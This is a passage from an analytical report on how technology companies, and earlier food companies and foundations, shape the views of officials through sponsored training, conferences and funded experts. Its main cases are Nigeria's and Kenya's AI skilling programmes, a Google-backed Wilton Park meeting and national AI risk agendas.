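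Tech and Biz (2024) reported that the commission's head, Vincent Olatunji, discussed the training at an online meeting in December 2024 with Nonye Ujam of Microsoft and Olubayo Adekanmbi, who runs Data Science Nigeria. Ujam is Microsoft's director of government affairs for West Africa, according to ITPulse's *Why we empowered 350,000 more Nigerians with AI skills* (2025). As with Intel's agreement with the African Development Bank, the person who handled the gift also handles the company's relations with governments.

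The training was ready by April 2025. Staff from several departments would study real cases online and in person, and could earn 26 certifications in technical, legal, compliance and operational subjects. NDPC (2025) describes Adekanmbi as leading a team from Microsoft and speaking for the company, although he heads a non-profit, Data Science Nigeria. The non-profit also receives money from Google.org, and it has now both helped with the national AI strategy and trained one of the strategy's likely enforcers.

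Few African data protection regulators have staff who can audit an algorithm, so the need for training is real. The technical certifications probably carry little risk, since encryption works the same way whoever teaches it. The legal and compliance subjects are riskier, because data protection law uses words like "adequate" and "necessary", and officials have to decide what these mean in practice. An official who first learns this from cases that a cloud company has paid someone to teach could mistake the company's usual practice for what the law requires. Whether this happened depends on the teaching materials, which the commission's announcement does not describe in detail.

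The commission and the company are on friendly terms. When Jeff Bullwinkel, Microsoft's deputy general counsel for the region, visited, Olatunji thanked the company for supporting the commission since it was founded. NDPC also reports that Bullwinkel wanted to work with regulators on a single data protection standard for Africa. Whether strict or lax, such a standard would give Microsoft one set of rules to follow instead of dozens. Whether the commission still enforces the law against large companies matters much more than politeness at a meeting, which proves very little.

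Kenya's programme is broader, and its government has more formal control. The Kenya School of Government's *The Regional Centre of Competence* sets a target of training 100,000 public servants from ministries and counties in three years. Microsoft took part when officials approved the training plan, according to UNDP's *Kenya Validates Training Blueprint For Its Public Service*, and attended the project board's first meeting. Tech-ish's *Microsoft leads push to train 100,000 Kenyan public servants in AI* describes the company as central to teaching the curriculum.

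But a senior Kenyan official and a UNDP representative chaired that board meeting, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya unveils AI skilling project for 100,000 public servants*, so the government can ask for changes. The subjects listed in UNDP's *Africa Center of Competence for Digital and Artificial Intelligence Skilling*, such as systems thinking and strategic foresight, do not depend on any company's software. Google also contributes to the centre. Microsoft is most likely to gain future customers in Kenya, whereas in Nigeria it could also gain a more sympathetic regulator.

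### Do courses change decisions?

Company-funded training could change an official's decisions in three ways. It could teach her skills, such as how to find errors in a company's risk assessment. It could change which questions she asks first, for example whether a rule will slow adoption or whom a system might harm. It could also make her more willing to trust the company that paid. A single course can do all three, but only the added skill is clearly good for the public.

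The most detailed evidence on framing comes from American judges. In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2024), Ash, Chen and Naidu studied the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week economics course that ran from 1976 to 1998 with substantial funding from corporations and pro-business foundations. Judges stayed free at a beachside hotel and could bring their families. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

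Ash and colleagues looked at how each judge decided cases before and after the course, compared with other judges on the same court in the same year. Simply comparing attendees with non-attendees would have been misleading, because judges who like economics might be keener to sign up. It helped that the course had more applicants than places and took them in order of application, so when a judge attended depended partly on their place in the queue. Courts also assigned cases more or less at random, which prevented judges from choosing cases that suited their new ideas.

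After the course, appeals judges used more economic language in their opinions and voted more often against regulatory agencies, particularly on labour and the environment. Trial judges became more likely to send offenders to prison. Ash and colleagues estimated in an early 2017 draft that sentences were 20%, or ten months, longer once a Supreme Court ruling had given judges more discretion, but in the later version they describe the result as a higher chance of prison.

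Ash and colleagues can't completely rule out that some judges chose when to attend because their views were already changing. Some judges also took advanced courses afterwards, which may account for part of the effect.

Gratitude for a free holiday could explain why judges voted in ways that pleased business donors, but it doesn't explain harsher sentences well, because the donors had no obvious interest in those. The course taught that severe penalties deter crime, so the sentencing result suggests that its ideas changed what judges did, though goodwill may also have had an effect.

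The material was also mainstream economics, and the lecturers included Paul Samuelson, a liberal, as well as Milton Friedman. But George Priest, who taught there regularly, recalled that the liberal economists were limited to topics they did not know well, and said that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." A course can have distinguished teachers from both sides and still lean one way, depending on who teaches what. Similarly, an official can infer from the Stanford lectures in Apolitical's course that the material is sound, but not whether the course leaves out a subject she needs.

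Ash and colleagues also cite studies of regulators and mayors. Azgad-Tromer and Talley (2017) found that after training in finance, American utility regulators set prices more in line with standard financial theory. This is the closest case to that of Nigeria's data protection staff, because the learners were regulators and the course was technical. The training may have made the regulators more skilled, if the theory gives the right price, or it may have changed how they framed the decision, if they thought less about whether poor households could afford their bills.

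In Brazil, an upper-middle-income state, Hjort and colleagues (2021) randomly chose which mayors would learn the results of experiments on economic policy. Mayors who received the results changed their beliefs and some of their policies. Because the mayors were chosen at random, this is stronger causal evidence than the study of judges, and it shows that officials outside the richest countries act on what they are taught. The evidence concerns knowledge, which is the main part of skill. However, the mayors received research findings rather than a company's account of its own industry, and the experiment gives no reason to think that officials would ignore a one-sided selection of facts.

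The evidence on judges applies only partly to AI training for officials. Two weeks in a hotel with famous economists is a much stronger treatment than four hours online, and a judge can act alone on a new idea, while an official usually has to convince a superior. But officials may be easier to influence in one respect, because those new to AI may have no other way of thinking about it, whereas the judges had decades of legal training to weigh against the economics.

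There is one account of an AI course changing how people view AI. Edward Kipkalya, who works for a Kenyan leadership foundation, took *AI Fundamentals* and then ran sessions for young public servants, many of whom feared losing their jobs to AI. Apolitical reports that 40% of them came to see AI as a way to create jobs and improve services, though Kipkalya's quoted estimate is at least half. Apolitical presents this as a success, but it is unsettled whether AI will destroy more jobs in Kenya than it creates, so the participants' earlier view was not necessarily mistaken. If they later work on AI policy, they may give less attention to unemployment.

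### What the programmes publish about results

Apolitical publishes more data than most training providers, but nearly all of it covers attendance or learners' self-assessments. At Google's annual developer conference in May 2026, Apolitical announced that 75% of learners felt more confident using AI. In surveys with more than 10,000 responses, 84% agreed that the training had made them more effective and 87% that it was relevant to their work.

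Those surveys cover only about 2% of the officials Apolitical counts, if each person answered once, and people who enjoyed a course are more likely to answer. Confidence is also an awkward goal, because an official who gains confidence but not competence becomes more dangerous with an AI tool and more likely to accept a supplier's assurances.

Even the headcounts can overstate how many officials took a course. Apolitical's 2025 figure of 100,000 public servants included everyone who had visited the site to use its AI material, while about 62,000 had enrolled in a course. Completion is a better measure where available. In the United Arab Emirates, a rich country where the introductory course is compulsory, 50.5% of those enrolled had finished it after two months.

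Microsoft similarly reports that its programme has reached 350,000 Nigerians with AI skills. In May 2026, the minister hosted an event where the five best performers from the data protection commission's training received recognition. The commission's *Balancing Innovation and Privacy* (2026) refers to the programme's "real impact" and to staff applying what they had learned, but gives no example of a case they handled differently.

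None of these figures distinguish skill from framing or goodwill. Skill would be the easiest to test. An examiner could give staff a company's privacy assessment with planted errors before and after the course and count how many they find. To test framing, the examiner could describe a new AI product, ask officials to list its risks before and after training, and note which risks they stop listing. To test goodwill, the examiner could compare how officials treat the funder and its competitors in otherwise identical cases.

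The African Development Bank is well placed to run such tests because officials have to apply. If there are more applicants than places, the Bank could choose by lottery who starts first and compare them with those still waiting. This would be more reliable than the queue Ash and colleagues used, and would cost very little.

### Benefits, costs and alternatives

The best argument for company-funded training is that officials already use AI. In a July 2025 poll of 304 members of Apolitical's community, 82% used generative AI at work but only 25% had received any training in it. People who join such a community are probably keener on AI than most officials, so the true figures may be lower, but the gap is large. An official who pastes citizens' medical records into a chatbot can already do serious harm, so a free course that warns against this is worth having regardless of who funds it.

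Using an existing course also saves time. Rwanda could hardly have written its own and put nearly 200,000 people through it as quickly. Governments can also adapt the courses they are given. Brazil's national school of public administration is tailoring Apolitical's courses to its own civil servants, and a ministry that did the same could add a lesson on deepfakes or worker surveillance.

The argument that officials would otherwise go untrained is weaker, at least in Kenya. The Kenya School of Government also offers the UN-funded course from UNESCO and Oxford, and the European Union paid for the course that UNESCO and ITU held in Nairobi in May 2026, according to the Joint SDG Fund. These funders have their own interests, but none of them sells office software to the Kenyan state. A smaller country that attracts fewer donors may not have these alternatives.

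The case against company-funded training is strongest for regulators, where the risk is greatest and the money is easiest to replace. When a clerk learns from Google how to write a better prompt, the worst likely result is that her office buys Google's product. A regulator's staff have to judge whether companies like Microsoft are obeying the law, and a slight change in what they consider normal could affect every case they handle. Regulators also have far fewer staff, so a government or an aid agency could pay for independent training for a few dozen inspectors at a small fraction of the cost of training an entire civil service.

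## Sponsored conferences and funded experts

Officials also learn about AI at conferences. Convening means paying for or organising a meeting where officials, companies and experts discuss policy. It reaches far fewer people than an online course, but they are often the people about to write the rules. Invitations are valuable to small ministries, which could rarely afford to bring together counterparts from a dozen countries themselves.

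A sponsor can influence such a meeting without telling anyone what to say:

- It can choose the question. A meeting on how to adopt AI will mostly produce advice on adoption, however freely people speak.
- It can supply the background paper, which gives busy participants their categories and figures.
- It can suggest guests. If no trade union attends, software that monitors workers may never come up.
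- It can pick speakers, who get half an hour to make a case while a sceptic in the audience gets one question.
- It can help with the summary, which is all that most officials will ever see of the meeting.

Organisers sometimes censor their own programmes without a sponsor asking them to. *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* (Gunnarsson, Ruskin and colleagues, 2023) cites a conference in Brazil, an upper-middle-income state, whose organisers cancelled a debate on childhood obesity for fear of putting off sponsors.

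### Coca-Cola at the exercise congresses

Coca-Cola's sponsorship is unusually well documented because US Right to Know, a group that investigates the food industry, used freedom-of-information laws to obtain researchers' emails. Gunnarsson and colleagues reviewed 11,488 pages, which mentioned 239 events between 2009 and 2018. Coca-Cola had funded 158 of them, paying the organiser in 28 cases, going through another organisation in 70 and paying speakers directly in 60. Gunnarsson's team found no disclosure of the speaker payments in the conference programmes. These figures can't be generalised to all conferences because US Right to Know had picked universities whose researchers were already known to work with industry.

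The clearest trade of money for programme time was at the 2012 International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health in Sydney. The congress received $100,000 from the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, which Coca-Cola had set up. Rhona Applebaum, who headed the institute and was Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer, told a group of scientists that the sponsorship "allowed us two panels" and that the company had no part in designing them except to suggest a topic area. According to the programme, the panels covered sedentary behaviour and the future of physical activity policy and research.

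A congress on physical activity was bound to discuss exercise, so these topics prove little by themselves. The five email exchanges in Wood, Ruskin and Sacks (2020), *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health*, are more revealing. They date from February 2012 to June 2014 and concern the Sydney congress and the next one, in Rio de Janeiro. In a memo to scientists it funded, Coca-Cola claimed "no involvement in the deliberations about the agenda, topic areas and speakers". But Applebaum encouraged two of those scientists to submit papers, Kenneth Fox on behaviour change and Steven Blair on energy balance, the idea that weight depends on matching the calories people eat to those they burn. Both gave talks along those lines in Sydney.

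Pedro Hallal, chairman of the Rio congress, wrote that he and Applebaum had decided on a session about a Coca-Cola-funded study of childhood obesity "as part of our sponsorship agreement". He suggested 90 minutes and four or five speakers, and she promised help with travel. A critic who attended complained in *The Lancet* that Coca-Cola was everywhere at the congress. The audience therefore almost certainly knew that the company was a sponsor, but had no way of knowing that the session was part of the sponsorship agreement.

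Greenhalgh (2019) reports in *Soda industry influence on obesity science and policy in China* that Coca-Cola tended to fund scientists who already put exercise first. The funding therefore probably didn't change what they thought. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, it was a subsidy, which gives an existing opinion a larger audience.

By 2014 Coca-Cola had a plan to take that opinion to governments. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) analysed the company's internal proposal for a network of scientists called the Global Energy Balance Network. Coca-Cola wanted the network to act as an "honest broker" in the argument over obesity. The network would hold one-to-one meetings with policy-makers and nominate its members for "key government panels". In the proposal, Coca-Cola compared this programme to a political campaign.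 The company spent $1.5 million on the network before the *New York Times* exposed the connection in 2015.

This is strong evidence of what Coca-Cola wanted from scientists and conferences, but it is no evidence that the plan worked. Gunnarsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe any later effects.

### Exercise and obesity policy in China

Greenhalgh, an anthropologist at Harvard, looked for such an effect in China, now an upper-middle-income state. She studied the Chinese branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a non-profit that a Coca-Cola vice-president founded in 1978 and that companies mainly fund. Chen Chunming, a nutritionist, set up the branch in 1993. She had been the first president of the academy that became China's Center for Disease Control, where the bureaucracy and lack of research money frustrated her. By 2003 her branch had worked out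 a threshold for obesity in Chinese adults and drafted guidelines that the health ministry issued in its own name.

Greenhalgh went through the branch's newsletters from 1999 to 2015 and sorted its obesity activities by subject:

| Period | Activities | Mainly diet | Mainly exercise | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2003 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2004–2009 | 30 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
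| 2010–2015 | 30 | 7 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

Judging by the statistical tests in Greenhalgh's *Online Supplemental Content* (2019), the newsletters are good evidence that exercise joined the programme after 2003, but weaker evidence that it pushed diet out. The share of activities that covered exercise at all rose from zero to 53%, and then to 73%. The first rise is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), but the second could be (p = 0.18), and so could the changes in work on diet. The first rise also has a partly innocent explanation, since Greenhalgh accepts that the branch was partly responding to a 2004 World Health Organization strategy that treated diet and exercise as equally important.

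Twelve foreign experts, not counting an economist from the US Centers for Disease Control, spoke at the branch's six international conferences on exercise. Ten had ties to Coca-Cola, ILSI or an exercise programme that Coca-Cola funded. Blair spoke at three of the conferences. Greenhalgh considers all the speakers well-known specialists who deserved a hearing. But a Chinese researcher who heard only them could easily have concluded that American scientists agreed that exercise was the main remedy, when most did not think so.

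National plans later adopted the branch's language, including "energy balance" and "eating and moving in balance". Their dietary targets were mostly limited to salt. The World Health Organization recommends taxing sugary drinks and restricting food advertising to children, but China had neither policy.

ILSI's *Setting the Record Straight* (2019) replies that Chinese policy has always combined diet with exercise. It adds that at least three companies must fund every ILSI project, so that none dominates, and that ILSI never makes policy recommendations. The three-company rule is weak protection because most of the 38 companies supporting the Chinese branch in 2015 were food multinationals with a shared interest in avoiding taxes on food and drink. In the same statement, ILSI describes giving "technical support and recommendations" for two sets of national guidelines, which is hard to reconcile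 with its claim that it never makes policy recommendations. But ILSI is right that those guidelines told people to change their diets.

Whether this was agenda capture depends on whether the alternative was no funding or funding without conditions. Greenhalgh said in the Harvard Gazette's *Researcher finds Coke's fingerprints on health policy in China* (2019) that the branch was "the only entity that had any money and interest" in obesity. Without it, China might have done less about obesity for several years. With the same money and no conditions, however, the government would probably have heard more about taxing and regulating food, where the sponsors had most to lose. Greenhalgh writes that the impact cannot be measured precisely, and health ministry officials did not answer her interview requests, so the ministry's reasons remain unknown.

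Few of the Chinese specialists she interviewed saw any conflict of interest. Many admired Coca-Cola's generosity and expertise and regarded company funding of research as normal. ILSI also banned product advertising at its events, which convinced its leaders that the science was free of commercial bias. The ban would have stopped a speaker from praising a drink, but organisers could still have left critics off the programme.

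An AI ministry in a lower-income state is now in much the same position as China's health ministry was around 2000. The subject is new, the government has little money for it, and foreign experts seem far ahead. A company that pays for most of the meetings doesn't have to suppress other views, because nobody else is paying to have them presented.

### Google and the Wilton Park meeting

The most detailed public account of a company-backed AI meeting for poorer countries comes from Wilton Park, a British foreign office agency that hosts policy discussions. It held a meeting on AI in government from 11 to 13 May 2026, in partnership with Google and the foreign office. According to Wilton Park's *Trust technology and global partnerships*, representatives of 17 countries in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa took part. Given these regions, the countries probably included upper-middle-income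 states as well as lower-income ones.

Google did not hide its part. Its name is on the cover of the report, Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026), published in September. The report also makes it possible to check most of the ways a sponsor can influence a meeting:

| Part of the meeting | What happened |
|---|---|
| Question | How adopting AI can transform public services |
| Background | A report that Google commissioned from the consultancy PwC, and an earlier Wilton Park meeting on AI in Africa |
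| Guests | Governments, international organisations, companies, academics and civil society; the report doesn't name them |
| Speakers | Included a session with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory |
| Summary | By a rapporteur, Timothy Persons, with one named collaborator from Wilton Park and one from Google |

The background paper, PwC's *AI works for governments*, clearly influenced the Wilton Park report. The paper sorts countries into four types by how ready they are for AI: explorers, infra ready, governance ready and leaders. The report's highlights present the same four types as a theme that emerged from the discussion.

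The opening remarks at the Wilton Park meeting referred to the four pillars of "AI Sprinters", the 2024 Google report that Nigeria's ministry had summarised in its draft strategy. The pillars appear in the conclusions at the front of the Wilton Park report as "the four enablers" that governments "must" advance: cloud-first policies, national AI skills, modernised data systems and risk-based regulation. The conclusions don't give their source. An official who read both the Nigerian draft and the British report might think that an African ministry and a European agency had independently reached the same view, although both were repeating Google's advice.

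The highlights also claim that where public services are already under strain, failing to adopt AI carries a risk "comparable to the risks of deployment". This could well be true of some uses. If a rural clinic has no doctor, a patient may be worse off with no diagnosis than with an imperfect one from software. The claim is much less plausible for a system that decides which families lose their benefits, since a ministry without one can keep using its present staff. The report gives no figures for either risk, so the general claim is unsupported. In the fuller account of the discussion, participants agree only that non-adoption "also carries risks", which is a reasonable caution but does not mean the two risks are similar in size. The highlights then use the stronger claim to argue that governments are under time pressure, which leaves them less time to inspect what they buy.

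Yet the same report makes recommendations that a cloud company is unlikely to have chosen. It calls for binding rules on high-risk AI, especially in public administration, with audits and a right to challenge decisions. It recommends that public contracts include exit plans and protect against vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier is too expensive to be practical, and that governments check whether a supplier may train its models on their data. It suggests that smaller models run locally may be cheaper than the most advanced ones and give a state more control. It also calls for funding so that civil society, academics, and consumer and disability groups can take a real part in decisions.

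This mixture makes it hard to believe that Google controlled what people said or vetoed what the rapporteur wrote. Its influence shows more in where the document places its recommendations. The binding rules, the lock-in clauses and the money for independent groups appear in the accounts of individual sessions, deep in a 28-page document. None of them is among the four priority actions at the front, which are a guide to building public trust, a shared collection of AI projects, training for officials and new ways to finance infrastructure. A minister with only ten minutes to spend on the document would read that cloud-first policy is essential but miss the advice on how to leave a cloud contract.

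That order may have other explanations. Binding rules may have had less support in the room than a trust guide, and meeting organisers like priorities that nobody will object to. The report is also one man's interpretation, according to its disclaimer, and he used AI tools to help draft parts of it. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Timothy Persons* profiles a man with the rapporteur's name who was a partner at PwC from 2023 to 2026. If he is the rapporteur, people connected with PwC produced both the summary and the background paper, although nothing indicates that he worked on the paper for Google.

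The meeting's question may have mattered more than any of this. Participants who discuss AI in public services will naturally recommend rules for public services, and most of the report's tougher advice concerns how governments behave. Participants did raise misinformation, harm from online platforms and the concentration of corporate power, but the report offers no advice on recommendation algorithms or on private employers who monitor their staff. A meeting on how to regulate AI companies would have covered those subjects, and Google would have had less reason to pay for it. Apolitical's introductory course has a similar gap.

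### Paying the people who speak

A sponsor can also fund the organisations that experts work for, so that experts it indirectly supports attend meetings in which it has no role. The best evidence comes from studies of foundation funding in Europe. Because the countries studied are rich and the main funder is the Gates Foundation, these studies are better evidence of how such funding works than of how large its effects would be elsewhere.

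*Private capital in a public field* (Gerdkamp, Luetke Lanfer and Saint, 2026) draws on interviews with 11 people in German global health policy, from government, universities, charities, companies and foundations. One government interviewee described a circular industry in which the Gates Foundation funds the Global Fund, the Global Fund funds charities, and the charities lobby governments to give more. A minister could mistake the charities' requests for independent public demand.

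Another interviewee explained how dependence on funding leads organisations to withhold criticism. The head of an organisation with a team of 20 can turn down the foundation's money and lay them off, or take it and "swallow critique". No one at the foundation has to ask for this silence, and it is almost impossible to detect from outside because the criticism is never written.

The interviewees also credited foundations with bringing together people who had not previously talked to one another and keeping programmes going when public budgets shrank. Some blamed governments for leaving a gap that private money then filled. However, the study began as a master's thesis project, and its sample is very small. Only two of the nine government officials and two of the nine foundation staff the researchers approached agreed to talk. Several refused because they feared being recognised or harming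 their careers, so the most critical people may be missing.

De Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton (2025), in *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries*, followed the money itself. They examined 261 grants that the foundation had labelled as advocacy and policy, to 114 organisations in Britain, Germany and France between 2007 and 2024. They put the total at over $400 million, although their figures for the three countries add up to $381 million. In each country one charity received larger and longer grants than the rest:

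| Country | Advocacy and policy grants | Main partner | How much of its budget came from the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $267 million | Save the Children | About a third of its policy and advocacy budget |
| Germany | $81 million | DSW, a population charity | Over a quarter of its whole budget |
| France | $33 million | Focus 2030 | Over 90% of its whole budget |

These percentages matter more than the dollar amounts. Save the Children could survive losing its advocacy grant, but Focus 2030 probably could not. The director of the foundation's Berlin office also sits on DSW's board of trustees. News organisations received about $35 million to report on development and global health, including $12 million for *The Guardian*. ODI, a British think tank, received $12 million to find and produce development success stories. Those stories may be true, but no matching grant funded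 a search for failures.

It is less certain whether any of this changed a government's policy. The grant database describes each grant's purpose in a few vague words, and meeting records rarely show who persuaded whom. A former head of the foundation told a British parliamentary committee that in good intellectual dialogue, it is sometimes hard to say who influenced whom. The foundation also lost on the issue it cared about most in these countries. Many of its grants were meant to maintain support for foreign aid, but several major donor governments have cut their aid budgets heavily since 2023. A funder can therefore have a large influence on whom a government hears from and still not get the policy it wants.

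### Company money for African experts

A similar study of AI companies in Africa would be harder. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues were able to use a public list of more than 35,000 grants that the Gates Foundation keeps up to date. Companies often announce gifts one at a time, and much of what they give is staff time or cloud credits, which might never appear in such a list.

Some of the money goes to universities. In November 2026, a programme funded by Google's charity to teach advanced AI at African universities started in upper-middle-income South Africa, with lecturers from five universities (Whitehead, 2026, *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities*). More people who understand advanced AI would help regulators as well as companies. A difficulty arises when a ministry wants an independent opinion on a Google product and turns to a university department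 that Google's charity has supported. The lecturers may be willing to criticise the company, but the German interviews suggest that this depends on how much of the department's budget is at stake and whether anyone else would replace it.

Among organisations that advise on policy, Data Science Nigeria is still the clearest case. It had other funders besides Google's charity, so no single funder could easily have silenced it. One case is too few to establish how much African policy institutes depend on technology companies. An institute with many donors can still get nearly all its money from one, so the most useful figure for it to publish would be the share of its income that comes from its largest funder.

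The risk is probably greater in a small country than in Germany. Berlin has many research institutes, so the government can compare advice from several of them. If a lower-income state has only one university group working on AI policy, a modest grant could reach every local expert the ministry might call. This is an inference from the European studies and the staff-day model, and nobody seems to have tested it.

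### Do governments need companies in the room?

The policy researcher Chinasa Okolo, who worked on Nigeria's AI strategy and now works on AI at the United Nations, has criticised the presence of companies at AI policy meetings. Before India's AI summit in February 2026, she complained in *Reframing Impact* (Okolo, 2026) that someone from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or Hugging Face is there whenever she takes part in such discussions. She gives Meta as an example of how this affects the discussions, arguing that it prefers to talk about the AI models it lets others download and avoids questions about harm from the algorithms on its own platforms, including WhatsApp.

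Okolo's complaint about which subjects get discussed fits the rest of the evidence well. Coca-Cola, for example, was willing to discuss obesity as long as the discussion was about exercise. She also argues that companies influence how governments regulate AI, for instance by pressing for weaker data privacy rules, but she doesn't name a rule that changed as a result. Her criticism carries some weight because she and Meta's staff both contributed to Nigeria's strategy. Her involvement also shows that the process included at least one person who distrusts the companies.

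She would prefer governments to learn more from one another. A ministry considering a language model could ask another African government what its model cost and whether it helped deliver services. The answer would be more useful than a company's success story, but officials would have to admit failures to their peers, and many will be reluctant to do so with donors listening.

Organisers usually reply that companies know things governments need. ILSI, which ran the Chinese conferences, defends its mix of industry, government and academic scientists by saying it "fills knowledge gaps" that no one group could fill alone. The argument is stronger for AI than for soft drinks. Public scientists can test what sugar does to the body without Coca-Cola's help, but only the developer of an AI model knows how it was trained, which faults turned up in private testing and what the next version will cost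 to run.

Companies' special knowledge justifies asking them questions, and perhaps requiring them to answer, but it doesn't explain why they should commission the background paper or help with the summary. A company also doesn't necessarily share that knowledge once it has a seat. In Wilton Park's account, the session with Google DeepMind covered building AI with communities, starting with low-risk projects, and AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Officials could have read all of that online. The account includes no prices, error rates or contract terms, which a ministry most needs to know before it buys.

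## Which AI risks reach national agendas

If courses, meetings and help with drafting change what officials worry about, the change should appear in the risks that governments write down. Nigeria is a good place to look because Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the main workshop for its AI strategy. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is a useful comparison. Its acknowledgements list UNESCO for technical support but no company, so it can stand in for a strategy written without company help. The Union's Executive Council adopted it in July 2024, a month before Nigeria published its draft. The comparison is imperfect, since a continental body doesn't have to run a police force or attract a data centre.

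Google's policy staff set out the company's view in two short papers. *A Blueprint for a New Era of African Innovation* (Avni, 2024) summarises a report on African AI policy that Google commissioned from the consultancy Nextrade Group. *10 policy gold standards for AI leadership* (Huang and Shmooely, 2025) gives ten recommendations for emerging economies.

### What is on each list

| Risk | Nigeria's draft (risk chapter) | African Union (risk list and safety section) | Google's two papers |
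|---|---|---|---|
| Missing out on AI | Yes, as slow adoption and an "intelligent divide" | Yes, as the AI divide | Yes, the main theme |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Partly, in advice on data rules |
| Job loss | Yes | Yes | No, only training |
| Data-labelling work | No | No | No |
| Surveillance | No | Yes | No |
| Market concentration | Partly, as "concentration of power" | No | No |
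| Reliance on foreign suppliers | No | Yes, as a threat to sovereignty | No |
| Misuse | Yes, including misinformation | Yes, including fraud and weapons | No |
| Catastrophe or loss of control | Yes, as "existential risks" and goal alignment | Partly, as military AI that escalates a conflict | No |

A "no" in the Google column is weaker evidence than a "no" in the other two. Both Google papers are blog posts that recommend policies, neither is meant to list risks, and they represent only one company. The dangers Google's staff mention are missing out on AI and fragmented regulation. Huang and Shmooely call AI adoption "a national imperative" and advise governments to check how existing laws apply before writing new ones for AI. Avni recommends regulating high-impact uses of AI but doesn't name the harms such rules would prevent.

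Nigeria's column probably overstates how worried the ministry was. FMCIDE lists 25 risk factors in its risk chapter but proposes remedies for only six problems. Most of the six are threats to the strategy itself, such as a shortage of money or slow adoption by business. The only one rated "extreme" is ethical concerns, which the ministry defines as "public distrust in AI due to ethical issues like bias and privacy violations". On that definition, a campaign that persuaded people to trust a biased system would reduce the risk. The proposed remedies include a public awareness campaign to promote trust, alongside ethics principles and regulation.

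Elsewhere in the draft, the ministry also plans to help workers by studying which jobs automation threatens most and by making legal changes such as retraining programmes and tailored unemployment benefits. The risk chapter lists concentration of power and existential risk but offers no remedy for either, so the list is weak evidence that anyone in the ministry meant to work on them.

### How far company influence explains the gaps

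The African Union warns that AI from outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty, and that AI can help governments spy unlawfully on their citizens. The risk chapter in Nigeria's text covers neither, as one would expect if companies had influenced the text. It does list "dependence on AI", but that concerns reliance on the technology, whoever sells it.

Other rows of the table are evidence against company influence. Nigeria's list includes concentration of power, which a cloud company has little reason to want on a government's list, while the African Union's omits it. Both omit data labelling, the low-paid sorting and marking of images and text from which AI systems learn. African workers do some of this work for foreign firms. If company support had kept data labelling out of Nigeria's chapter, one would expect to find it in the African Union's text, which companies did not support.

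Governments have a simpler reason to leave surveillance off their agendas, which is that they do it themselves. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found credible evidence that 35 of 135 states had used AI in ways that pose serious risks to rights or democracy. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. Ugandan police, for example, credited facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). A ministry that describes such cameras as a risk may be criticising another part of its own government. The African Union can describe them that way more easily because it is not accusing any particular member.

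States also misuse AI for propaganda. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) accuses Kenya's government of using AI-generated content against the protests over its 2024 tax bill. Networks of accounts, many of them new, pushed pro-government hashtags with AI-generated images, some showing protesters carrying Russian flags. In Ethiopia, a former state minister shared an AI-generated video urging the country to acquire a port that belongs to Eritrea. Governments are unlikely to list either practice as a danger in their official strategies.

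Later draft policies are stronger evidence against simple capture. Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt have released drafts since January 2025 that treat dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, according to iAfrica's summary of reporting by the technology magazine Rest of World. South Africa, an upper-middle-income state, reached the same conclusion in a draft it withdrew in April 2026, after AI tools used in the writing had invented citations. These American companies include all three that supported Nigeria's workshop.

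This conflict of interest appears in official documents from countries where these companies pay for training. Lukes's third form of power would have kept it hidden, so the most extreme version of capture can be ruled out. A milder version remains possible, because a government can complain of dependence and still choose remedies that suit its suppliers, such as asking them to build data centres locally.

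Some governments have gone beyond complaining and refused foreign terms. Microsoft and its partner G42 planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, but the project stalled when the government would not commit to buying as much computing as the companies demanded. Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia rejected US-linked health-data agreements that would have sent citizens' records abroad. Both examples come from iAfrica. They concern contracts and data rather than AI rules, but they are better evidence of independence than a paragraph in a strategy, because refusing an offer can cost a government money.

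In 2024, Nigeria's competition and consumer protection regulator also fined Meta over the handling of Nigerian users' data. The regulator is separate from the ministry that ran the AI workshop, and it was enforcing older laws. Meta's support for the national strategy therefore did not protect it from every part of the Nigerian state, but the fine doesn't show whether that support softened the strategy.

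### Governments that want growth first

Officials may have prioritized growth and skills without any prompting. In 2021 UNESCO surveyed 32 African countries about what they needed to govern AI. According to the African Union, their shared priorities included data protection, using AI for economic growth, updating education and training, and supporting research. They also wanted better legal frameworks and more capacity among public servants, judges and members of parliament. The survey came more than a year before ChatGPT and three years before Google published "AI Sprinters", so neither can have created those priorities.

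The survey is good evidence on timing but weaker evidence on what officials would choose unprompted, because UNESCO decided what to ask and a government has reason to report a need for training to an agency that offers it.

For the Global Index, Adams and colleagues had researchers in 135 countries collect laws, policies and government projects from November 2023 to September 2025. The table gives the share of countries with any framework, binding or not, on selected topics.

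| Topic | Countries with a framework |
|---|---|
| Transparency of AI systems | 58% |
| Retraining workers | 53% |
| AI literacy | 53% |
| Children's rights | 41% |
| AI-enabled misinformation and violence | 36% |
| Local languages and culture | 35% |
| Protecting workers | 29% |
| Environmental effects | 27% |
| Disclosure of the government's own AI systems | 18% |

Governments are nearly twice as likely to have a framework for retraining workers as for protecting them from AI-driven surveillance, displacement or exploitation. They also favour transparency in general far more than disclosure of their own systems. These figures include rich countries, whose ministries don't depend on donated courses, so gifts to poor states can't fully explain the preference for retraining over protection. Companies may still influence this preference, since they lobby rich governments too.

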